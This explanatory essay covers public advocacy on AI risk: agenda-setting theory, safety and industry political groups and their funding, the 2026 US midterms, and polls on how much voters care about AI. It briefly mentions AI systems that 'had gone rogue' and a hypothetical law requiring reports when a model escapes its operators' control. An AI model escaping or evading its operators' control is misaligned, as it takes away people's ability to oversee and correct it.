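# Public engagement on AI risk: political agendas, elections and what individual involvement achieves

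## What does it mean to put AI risk on the political agenda?

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. In the United States and Britain, a few advocacy groups are trying to turn widespread but mild public worry about this into government action. NPR described the technical problem behind their work by asking how companies would keep something smarter than people on people's side if they built it. Researchers call this the alignment problem. It is most serious for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

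AI risk entered politics in 2023 through two open letters. In March the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Elon Musk signed, but the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not (Semafor, *The AI factions of Silicon Valley*, 2023). In May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic did sign. No pause followed, but by October 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Michigan, was calling for a ban on superintelligent AI. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described an electorate that wanted regulation after months of incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue. Democrats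 won control of Congress in the November midterms, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to AI data centers had helped shape key races. Campaigners on AI risk cannot simply count anger about a local data center as fear of losing control of AI, because the two are different concerns.

### Three agendas and one imaginary law

In political science, an agenda is a list of issues that some group of people is attending to. In the early 1970s, Roger Cobb and Charles Elder drew the basic distinction between two kinds. The "systemic" agenda, or public agenda, holds everything that members of a community commonly think deserves public attention. The "institutional" agenda, or government agenda, holds the items up for "the active and serious consideration of authoritative decision makers" (quoted in *The Policy Agenda*, 2025). John Kingdon, whose 1984 book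 still dominates the field, identified a third, shorter list inside the government agenda. This is the decision agenda, "a smaller set of items that is being decided upon" (Kingdon's phrase, as given in Knowt's student notes, *Agenda Setting (Week 7)*).

Suppose someone proposes a law on frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. The law would require any company that trains such a model to tell a federal agency within three days whenever the model escapes its operators' control.

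After an incident alarms the public, a pollster may find that most people support the proposal. That poll shows which side people take, but not the issue's salience, meaning how important it is to them compared with other issues. A voter can favor the reporting law and still choose a candidate on grocery prices. In mid-2025, BlueDot Impact, a British organization that trains people to work on AI safety, interviewed about 30 people in the field, mostly in the UK. They repeatedly said that most Britons said they were concerned about AI and supported regulating it, but that far fewer considered it a priority, so politicians had little reason to act.

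The influence of public attention also depends on which aspect of AI people discuss. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, describes a 2024 study by Schiff of whether public attention to AI on social media shapes what Congress attends to. Schiff found that it did for AI in general, but the effect held only for discussion of AI's economic side and not its ethical side, even though lawmakers were themselves talking about ethics more and more. It is hard to say which side a law about escaped models would fall on. Its sponsors ought to worry that it is not obviously an economic issue, because public attention to it may then not influence Congress.

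Getting onto the government agenda is the easier step. A single member of Congress can introduce a bill, and a hearing commits nobody to anything. Something close to the imaginary law reached this stage in October 2026, when a federal body called the Super Intelligence Force met for the first time. According to Hashim and Irwin, it commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and told one official to set up ways to report incidents. Officials were plainly paying serious attention, but no company was yet under a legal duty as a result.

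Most proposals stall between the government agenda and the decision agenda. Congress enacts only a few percent of the bills its members introduce. To move up, the reporting law needs a committee to approve it and party leaders to give it time on the floor. It then needs, in practice, 60 of the 100 senators, a matching vote in the House and a president willing to sign. Signé traces how scholars came to treat this as a separate stage with its own rules. Kingdon's original model explained how issues reach the agenda, but explained much less about why so many of them die there. In 2015, Herweg and colleagues split the process into two halves, with veto powers and party numbers mattering most in the second. Øvald added in 2024 that the first half usually produces a commitment rather than a finished proposal. A senator may have promised "something on incident reporting" before anyone has settled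 which agency takes the reports, what counts as an escape or what the penalty is, so opponents can support the promise in public and still fight each of these details.

Industry proposals also stall in Congress. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a much larger bill. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had supported the idea. The Senate rejected the moratorium after opposition from both parties.

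A sponsor whose AI bill stalls in Washington can try another venue, usually a state legislature. Political scientists call this venue shopping, and New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, is one result. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has become so bitterly contested in large part because it could close off the states while bills remain stuck in Congress. In Britain, ministers control most of the House of Commons timetable, so a proposal tends to fail before anyone publishes a bill, when a department decides it has more pressing things to do.

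### Inside and outside advocacy

BlueDot Impact uses "advocacy" for any activity meant to influence decisions in political, economic and social institutions, including public education, policy papers and protest. Inside advocacy means influencing policy by working directly with officials, usually out of public view, while outside advocacy means mobilizing the public, the press or voters. For the reporting law, an inside advocate would help committee staff draft the definition of "escape", and an outside advocate would get several thousand constituents to call their senator about the law.

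Election spending is a form of outside advocacy because it targets voters, but much of its effect is on politicians, who see what happened to a colleague and adjust. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, gave this as his reason for donating to candidates who take AI risk seriously. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) quotes his worry that politicians might "feel like they can't say anything" for fear of a rich and ruthless opponent. Other donors told Curi much the same, and said that party and specific policies mattered less to them.

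### Who is campaigning, and with whose money

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes the argument over AI as one among many competing camps rather than two clear sides. Even the groups that worry most about catastrophe are split in this way.

The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, does research and tries to persuade experts and governments to treat extinction from AI as a serious possibility. Its largest known backer has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which Curi describes as having close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute goes further and has called since 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Most of its money comes from a very large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin,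 a co-founder of Ethereum.

ControlAI, which began in London, also wants governments to prevent superintelligence, and puts much of its effort into briefing lawmakers. PauseAI, a volunteer movement founded in the Netherlands in 2023, holds protests and asks for an international agreement to stop training the most powerful general models until developers can show that the models are safe. Both groups are funded by donations. In March 2026, they and the Future of Life Institute signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. Other signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and a parents' group. Three years earlier, the signatories of such documents who drew notice were technologists.

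The electoral groups are newer. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, it wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The group describes itself as more supportive of regulation. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, spoke of "a strong and smart national regulatory framework" in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026), and all three Democrats it was endorsing had said that AI needs regulation. The case for this position is that companies cannot sensibly build one product to many state standards, and that any lasting federal law will need votes from both parties. Hashim and Irwin object that the group backed overriding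 state laws without an equivalent federal standard to replace them, which would leave less regulation than before.

The group copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's election fund. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes that method as building a huge reserve, spending it to punish candidates who favor unwelcome rules, and rewarding friends in both parties. The method has worked less smoothly for AI. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI staff in the autumn of 2026 that there were no plans for a second $25 million gift. Curi attributes this partly to a revolt inside the company.

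Public First began some months later in response to Leading the Future, and wants stronger safeguards and more oversight. Its central organization is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). At least $20 million of that came from Anthropic. Public First also has three election committees: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one that works with both parties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the bipartisan committee, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

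People disagree about whether this makes Public First a counterweight to the industry or another part of it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts both Anthropic's and OpenAI's money in a total of more than $180 million from AI companies and a few rich individuals, and treats all of it as an attempt to buy favorable policy. Public First's supporters would answer that a company paying for stricter rules on its own business differs from one paying to avoid them. That seems right, though a company can also want the particular strict rules that it finds easiest to meet.

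Tomorrow Together is an openly partisan Democratic group that launched in September 2026 and spent $4 million attacking four House Republicans for siding with the AI industry, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026). ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported that the group went on to two Senate races and, after the election, started work on an AI agenda for Democrats ahead of 2028. Hashim and Irwin count it among the safety groups. However, siding with the industry is a much broader charge than neglecting catastrophic risk, and voters could agree with it without having thought about superintelligence.

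### What each kind of group may legally do

These organizations differ in legal form as well as in aims, and their legal form determines much of what they can do. US nonprofits are known by the section of the tax code that covers them.

| Legal form | Lobbying for or against laws | Backing or opposing candidates | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US charity, 501(c)(3) | Limited | Forbidden | Mostly private; gifts are tax-deductible |
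| US advocacy nonprofit, 501(c)(4) | Unlimited | Allowed, but not as its main activity | Mostly private; gifts are not deductible |
| US super PAC | Possible, but not its purpose | Unlimited spending, independent of candidates; no gifts to them | Public |
| UK charity | Allowed in support of its charitable purpose | Forbidden | Mostly private; gifts attract tax relief |
| UK non-party campaigner | Unlimited | Allowed, within spending caps near elections | Larger gifts for election campaigning are public |

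American charity law restricts outside advocacy more than inside advocacy. A charity that opts for the tax code's fixed scale may spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying and a falling share of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. It may use no more than a quarter of that allowance to urge the public to press lawmakers about a bill. Publishing research does not count as lobbying, nor does warning of a danger without mentioning a bill, so the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023 was well within the rules. For work that goes further, the organization has a separate 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

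Super PACs grew out of court decisions in 2010, chiefly Citizens United v. FEC, in which the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates. A super PAC must name its donors, but a 501(c)(4) nonprofit generally does not have to. If the nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's public filing shows only the nonprofit's name. Americans call this "dark money". Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology companies' political spending, applies the term to Public First Action. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group with backing from tech workers, also pairs a nonprofit with a super PAC. Anthropic stipulated that its money for Public First Action must not be spent on elections, according to Sledge.

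The Campaign Legal Center has filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission against two super PACs in Leading the Future's network, American Mission and Think Big. It alleges that they sent more than 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence, hiding who finally received the money (Birnbaum, 2026).

In England and Wales, a charity may campaign for a change in the law if that serves its charitable purpose, but changing the law cannot be the reason it exists, and it may never support a party or candidate. A group whose whole aim is a ban on superintelligence would therefore normally set itself up as a company or an association and give up the tax relief. In the year before a general election, further rules apply to anyone, including charities, whose public campaigning could reasonably look like an attempt to influence votes. At the 2024 election,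 such a campaigner had to notify the Electoral Commission before spending more than £10,000 across the UK. UK broadcasters may not carry political advertising. An outsider campaigning for or against a particular parliamentary candidate could spend no more than £700, whereas in the US, Leading the Future spent over $8 million against a single candidate in a New York primary in 2026.

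## Why appeal to the public instead of working quietly with officials?

For years, the people who worried most about AI preferred to make their case in private. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field in which researchers, executives and the few policymakers they could reach dealt with the subject among themselves. They thought private meetings did more good than press coverage, and they feared that public attention would start a race to build superintelligence. That fear had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) made the danger widely known but also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

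By early 2026 some leading insiders had changed their minds and were appealing to the public. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, was touring with his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and spoke at a street protest. He and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had also met with Senator Bernie Sanders. The best argument for their change comes from research on company takeovers.

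### Business power and public attention

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands set their rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. Takeovers can put many people out of work, but voters rarely pay attention to the rules, so parties and legislatures mostly leave organized managers to write them. Culpepper found that managers owed this influence more to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference than to campaign donations. In the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), he summarized the finding: "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

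The imaginary law on reporting escaped models would have to define "escape". If no voter is following the bill, a committee aide will probably ask the companies, because they know the most about it, and even an honest, diligent aide may accept a definition so narrow that it covers almost nothing. If the same clause has been on the evening news for a week, the senator expects to defend it to voters and looks for a second opinion. If Culpepper is right, the AI industry's influence may depend less on super PACs than on its near-monopoly on knowledge of its own models.

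Business can win even when the public is paying attention. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, revisited the argument after ten years and found that companies had learned to fight in public. Swiss companies were united but still lost a popular vote on executive pay. They won one on inheritance tax after persuading the press that the tax would put small and medium-sized firms out of business. Culpepper also warned that public attention restrains business only when people see roughly the same news, which is less and less true.

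Companies are weaker when they are divided. After the financial crisis, Britain's big banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought for its own once they knew that David Cameron's government would force structural reform on them. AI companies were divided before any such law was certain. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for government regulation and for outside evaluators to have the same kind of access to AI companies as employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported pacing development, while other technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Officials under public pressure could use this split, as Cameron's government used the one between the banks.

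### Whether politicians follow public opinion

Culpepper's argument depends on politicians responding when voters care. The best-known US study of this suggests that they mostly ignore ordinary voters. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 policy questions from polls of Americans between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government made each proposed change within four years. They then estimated the separate influence of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups. USC Bedrosian Center's *Effect of Average American on U.S. Government’s Policies* quotes their conclusion that the average American's preferences had a "minuscule, near-zero" impact. Business groups and the affluent had substantial influence, while groups with a mass membership had little or none.

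Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical test tended to greatly underestimate the influence of people on middle incomes. When middle-income and affluent people disagreed, each group got its way about equally often. In 2017 J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reported that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent won 53% of the time. Gilens and Page replied that getting what you want because richer people want it too is not influence. That is a fair point about democracy, but it matters less to a campaign whose demand both groups support.

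The same study also found, more worryingly for AI campaigners, that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. So when polls show large majorities for AI regulation, it is much less likely to follow than those majorities suggest.

Paul Burstein, a sociologist, reached a more hopeful conclusion in a 2003 review of published studies. Public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases tested, and it usually still did after researchers accounted for interest group activity. The effect was stronger on issues the public considered important. However, Burstein argued in 2006 that such estimates were too high because researchers tend to study issues that are already prominent. On many proposals before Congress, most people have no real opinion for politicians to follow.

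Burstein's findings fit Culpepper's, and both suggest that campaigners should try to make AI matter more to people who already agree with them. But neither scholar ran an experiment. The public can start paying attention to an issue because a government is about to act on it, which makes attention seem to influence policy more than it does.

### Objections to mobilizing the public

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, rejects the idea of a popular movement altogether. According to Transformer, he thinks the demands that rally a crowd, such as moratoriums on data centers, do not necessarily make good policy. Newton (2026) similarly argues in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that if one state bans data centers, AI companies will build them in other states, abroad or even in space.

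Newton's history of social media suggests that the public may not get even a crude law. For about four years from 2018, Congress was angry at social media companies. It questioned Mark Zuckerberg, heard from a whistleblower with tens of thousands of pages of Meta's documents, and produced a 450-page antitrust report. The only resulting law was a TikTok ban that nobody enforced. Newton partly blames the lack of a coherent goal, since no one could agree on what "safe" social media would be. Efforts to legislate for "safe AI" could easily fail for the same reason.

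Some advocates feel uneasy about slogans for this reason. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, Miles, who makes videos explaining AI risk, said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, answered that audiences take away the broader message that AI is dangerous and that not building it is a feasible solution. Grace (2026) goes further in *Live disagreements with people around me*, arguing that the stakes of too much regulation are tiny compared with the stakes of too little, and that badly designed rules will very often just slow AI down by accident. This seems right about clumsy rules that apply to everyone, but it does not cover a rule that slows only the most careful company, or one that satisfies public anger and changes nothing.

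The objection that public appeals could polarize the issue is harder to answer. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, ran for president promising to fight the greenhouse effect, and within a generation climate change had become one of the issues that most divided the two parties. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post, attributes this split to motivated reasoning combined with social rewards. People gain from sharing the important beliefs of those around them, so they think of arguments for those beliefs more easily and avoid evidence against them. If a belief about AI comes to mark someone as a Democrat, better evidence for it may not persuade many Republicans.

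Advocates who work quietly with officials have a practical reason to fear that public campaigns will make AI policy partisan. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the morning after the November midterms, Hashim (2026) estimated that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need. A reader commenting on the Transformer article warned that its strategies could make the fight against the AI race partisan, and urged campaigners to court the right as well. The reader thought that permanent mass unemployment, with no way to improve one's life through work, would horrify the populist right if campaigners described it in the right's own terms.

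AI is not yet as partisan as climate change. Opponents in both parties defeated the moratorium on state AI laws, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration has support from both Christian leaders and trade unions. Keeping quiet would not protect this agreement across parties, because candidates and super PACs are already arguing about AI in public. Safety groups can choose how closely they align with one party. Tomorrow Together backs only Democrats, which risks making the issue more partisan for other groups that never agreed to take that risk.

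Campaigning can also make officials trust a group less. Some people BlueDot Impact interviewed in Britain thought that forcing an AI bill through might waste political capital on inadequate rules. They also thought it might endanger the access that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests companies' models, has to those models. Leicht worries about credibility more generally. He thinks the movement's best assets are expert standing and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could ruin both.

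The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, just over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want the labs shut. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Qureshi (2026), introducing an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, mentions that someone also shot at the home of a politician who had backed a data center.

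Transformer argues that political organizing gives angry people an alternative to violence, and that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. This is plausible, though the comparison is loose and nobody has tested it. One group can keep officials' trust while another holds protests, but only if the groups talk to each other. BlueDot Impact heard that British organizations sometimes made incompatible demands, which made it easier for the government to do nothing. Most of its interviewees wanted more public support for treating AI risk as a priority, even without a specific policy attached.

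The last objection is that a broad movement will spend its energy on things that barely reduce AI risk. Leicht fears that a campaign that takes up everyone's complaints about AI will eventually drop the one it began with, extinction. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organized constituencies that take part will shape the result. The safety groups cannot match the industry's money, so they need allies with power of their own. McCoy calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centers "symptoms" of one underlying problem, that a few unaccountable billionaires are trying to concentrate power in their own companies.

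The movement is narrow. The Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men and nearly all white. A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, and that extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

McCoy is probably right that the risk of extinction alone will not draw large crowds to a protest. But a coalition formed around data centers will judge its success by what happens to them, and some members could leave satisfied while frontier models were still being trained elsewhere. Akshyae Singh, who trains content creators to explain AI safety and wants a broader movement, complains that people in the field rarely act without proof that something will work. No such proof exists here. Safety groups would be wise to agree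 early with their allies on at least one demand that directly concerns frontier AI, such as reporting escaped models.

### When officials lose interest

Outside advocacy also takes time, and governments can lose interest in the meantime. The first international summit on the subject, held in Britain in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. Its successor in Paris in early 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and US vice president JD Vance said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers advice for such periods in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*.

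One of Whittlestone's suggestions is to raise officials' interest in AI risk, either by persuading them directly or by persuading the public, who can then press them. Another is to accept that officials lack interest and find measures that reduce AI risk while serving some other goal. A minister who cares about growth may fund AI tools for developing vaccines, which would also help against an engineered pathogen. One who cares about national security may pay for experts who can tell the government what new models can do. Whittlestone insists that the measures really serve the other goal, because advocates who use it only as a pretext for safety damage their integrity.

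She also advises advocates to draft laws that have no chance of passing now, so that they are ready if an incident changes the political mood. Most of this work is done quietly with officials, and it partly answers the complaint about crude rules. Public pressure can make a government want to act on escaped models within a week, but writing a good definition of "escape" takes longer.

### The argument of autumn 2026

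On September 9, 2026, AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that public attention to AI risk surged, then rose further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). By November, safety advocates were arguing about what people like Coxon should do. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a choice between convincing developers to stop advancing AI and making sure that the most responsible ones are in the lead.

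The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument with his post *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, a company that takes AI risk seriously must stop even if its rivals carry on. Its employees who share that concern should quit, including those who work on safety. A country that takes the risk seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others, such as China, do not.

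Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks that it probably will not happen. His fallback is Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarizes it as follows:

1. Safety-minded companies widen their lead over the others.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one system safe.
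4. They release it at the last moment before their rivals catch up.

If safety-minded people have already resigned, nobody is left to do any of this. Decker (2026) adds in *Three Points About AI Safety* that monitoring and delay cost money, and that only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. He argues that if the leaders paused now, those behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

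Buterin, the Future of Life Institute's biggest donor, objects that Plan C is in practice the same as the nationalist case for racing. In both, the good side must build dangerous AI quickly so that the bad side does not get there first. He calls this "small-coalition" thinking and points out that people on every side of a conflict tend to believe they are the good ones. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, makes the more practical criticism that Anthropic will probably have less than a month's lead to use for safety work. If that is right, Plan C loses most of its appeal, though CA23 grants that commercial success gives the company influence over policy and that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

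Other critics thought Alexander had picked an easy target. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defended a pause in which one company stops capability research, moves those staff to safety and product work, and starts again if nobody follows. The company would lose only some of its lead. Mowshowitz accepted that planning for the failure of a global pause was Alexander's strongest point, but argued that moderate versions of SURA would probably help Plan C as well. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander repeated that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated a related choice, between activism and technical safety work, and moved much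 closer to each other's positions.

The two sides disagree less about whether to mobilize the public than about what the public should demand. In Mowshowitz's summary of Alexander, mass awareness and well-informed politicians help Plan A, while Plan C depends on convincing the companies. Someone who wants responsible developers to stay ahead can support a public campaign for a treaty or for a law that binds every developer, but should oppose a national ban that leaves foreign rivals free or a boycott of the most careful company. For those who want developers to stop regardless, such a ban or boycott could be useful. So could resignations like Coxon's, because the public may more readily believe a warning from someone who gave up a job to make it. It can be hard to tell which side a campaign belongs to. The Stop the AI Race protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office, which looks like SURA,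 but Alexander could have endorsed one of their demands, that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else did too.

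## How much do voters care about AI, and how can anyone tell?

If business loses influence as an issue becomes more salient, as Culpepper found, campaigners need to know how salient AI is. Polls of the 2026 midterms produced very different results. In NBC News' exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as a major or crucial influence on their vote for Congress (Lundry 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

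Both figures can be accurate, because some AI polls measure which side people take, some measure how urgent they think the issue is, and some measure which issue they pick when they have to choose between AI and others. Large majorities of Americans want more regulation and call it urgent, but few pick AI ahead of prices or health care.

### Which side people take

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 US adult citizens conducted between February 17 and March 20, 2026. Of those surveyed, 65% said there had been too little government regulation of AI, and 8% said there had been too much. The share who said "too little" was 77% among Democrats, 72% among independents and 53% among Republicans. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% thought the government had done too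 little.

The center also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the highest share giving that answer in any area. Many voters evidently do not yet connect AI with one party, though the share saying Harris would have done better was still 65 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

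Americans view AI less negatively than the data centers that run it. In *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, Boudreau (2026) found in September that 51% of Americans viewed AI unfavorably and 42% favorably, while 58% viewed data centers unfavorably. Among people under 55, 58% of men and 36% of women viewed AI favorably. In YouGov's *National Pre-election Study* (2026), which surveyed 3,915 likely voters on October 27–30, 52% said building new data centers was bad for the country and 26% said it was good.

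Voters' answers depend heavily on how local the question is. Lundry reports that when Stockton University polled New Jersey voters, they split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. A campaigner could truthfully cite any of these results as New Jersey's opinion of data centers.

Poll answers also depend on the options offered. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Safety groups that want a pause should take this result seriously, but it is weak evidence against regulation because the more popular option included regulation.

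### How urgent people say it is

In a *Fox News Poll* of 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18, 2026, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026). Voters aged 65 and over were more likely to give one of these two answers (84%) than those under 30 (69%).

A respondent who calls one issue urgent can call ten others urgent too, without having to choose among them. When The Argument, a political magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

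In the same poll, 27% of voters said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 25% said this without ranking AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who held both views, or roughly 7% of those who considered extinction likely. Among all voters, 6% ranked AI as a top issue. The figures are rounded, so this comparison is rough, but believing that extinction is likely seems to have had little effect on people's political priorities.

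Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but did not oppose a ban in software engineering or manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended *Roe v. Wade*, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

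Other explanations are possible. Some people may vote on grocery prices because they expect extinction in a century or two, or because they think no politician can prevent it. Others may say "likely" to a pollster to express general dislike of AI, without having thought much about the probability. Campaigners would need to respond differently to each group, and the published figures do not separate them.

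### Why one poll gave 56% and another 1%

NBC's exit poll let voters rate several issues as important. Lundry reports that 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement, compared with 56% for AI and data centers. The percentages add up to 382, so the average voter gave one of those two ratings to nearly four of the five issues.

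Buchanan was describing a list of options. If each voter can pick only one, the options' shares must add up to 100%, and most voters pick prices. Suppose every voter cared most about prices and second most about AI. If a poll asked them to rate each issue, all of them could call AI a major factor, but none would choose it as the single most important issue.

Voters also gave many issues high ratings after the election. In Echelon Insights' *November 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026), 90% of voters thought the cost of living had contributed to the Republican defeat, 89% said the same of gas prices and 87% of the Iran war, though at most one of these can have been the main cause.

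The wording of a rating question can also inflate the result. Lundry describes a test of this by the polling firm TrueDot, in a national survey of 1,952 registered voters dated October 29. TrueDot randomly split the sample in half. It asked one half how much a candidate's stance on data centers had affected their choice, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether such stances had affected their choice at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote.

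TrueDot also asked people to choose the most important issue, and 3% chose data centers, which ranked 14th out of 15. Within this one survey, the figure for data centers fell from 57% to 33% when people could first say that data centers had made no difference, and to 3% when they had to choose a single issue.

OpenAI paid for this survey and presumably preferred low numbers, but that preference would not explain a gap between two random halves of one sample. Lundry concludes that people asked how much something mattered tend to say it mattered somewhat. This seems right, though the yes-or-no version may understate AI's influence. Someone whom the issue influenced slightly may say no because that is nearly true and ends the survey sooner.

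The polls also worded the subject differently. According to Lundry, NBC's question combined AI with data centers, while Cygnal's option was AI alone. A voter whose only complaint is that a data center will raise her electricity bill would count toward NBC's 56%, but would probably choose the cost of living from Cygnal's list. In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills were the top worry about data centers, at 23%, ahead of harms from AI at 15%.

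Figures from 2026 fall as the question forces people to be more selective:

| What people had to do | Subject | Poll | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate it as a factor in their vote | AI and data centers | NBC exit poll, November | 56% crucial or major | Lundry |
| Say how much it influenced their vote | Data centers | TrueDot, October | 57% a lot or some | Lundry |
| Say whether it had any influence, then how much | Data centers | TrueDot, October | 33% | Lundry |
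| Name policy priorities, with several allowed | AI | Navigator, September | 16% | Boudreau |
| Name their two top issues | AI | The Argument, May–June | 6% | Jain |
| Name the most important issue in their vote | Data centers | TrueDot, October | 3% | Lundry |
| Say what drove their vote | AI | Cygnal, November | 1% | Mills |

Even within a single rating question, the result depends on how many categories the reporter adds together. In NBC's poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" and another 33% called them a major factor, so a reporter could give the figure as 23% or 56%. According to Lundry, about one in four voters also called AI data centers crucial in the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

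### Was it a data center election?

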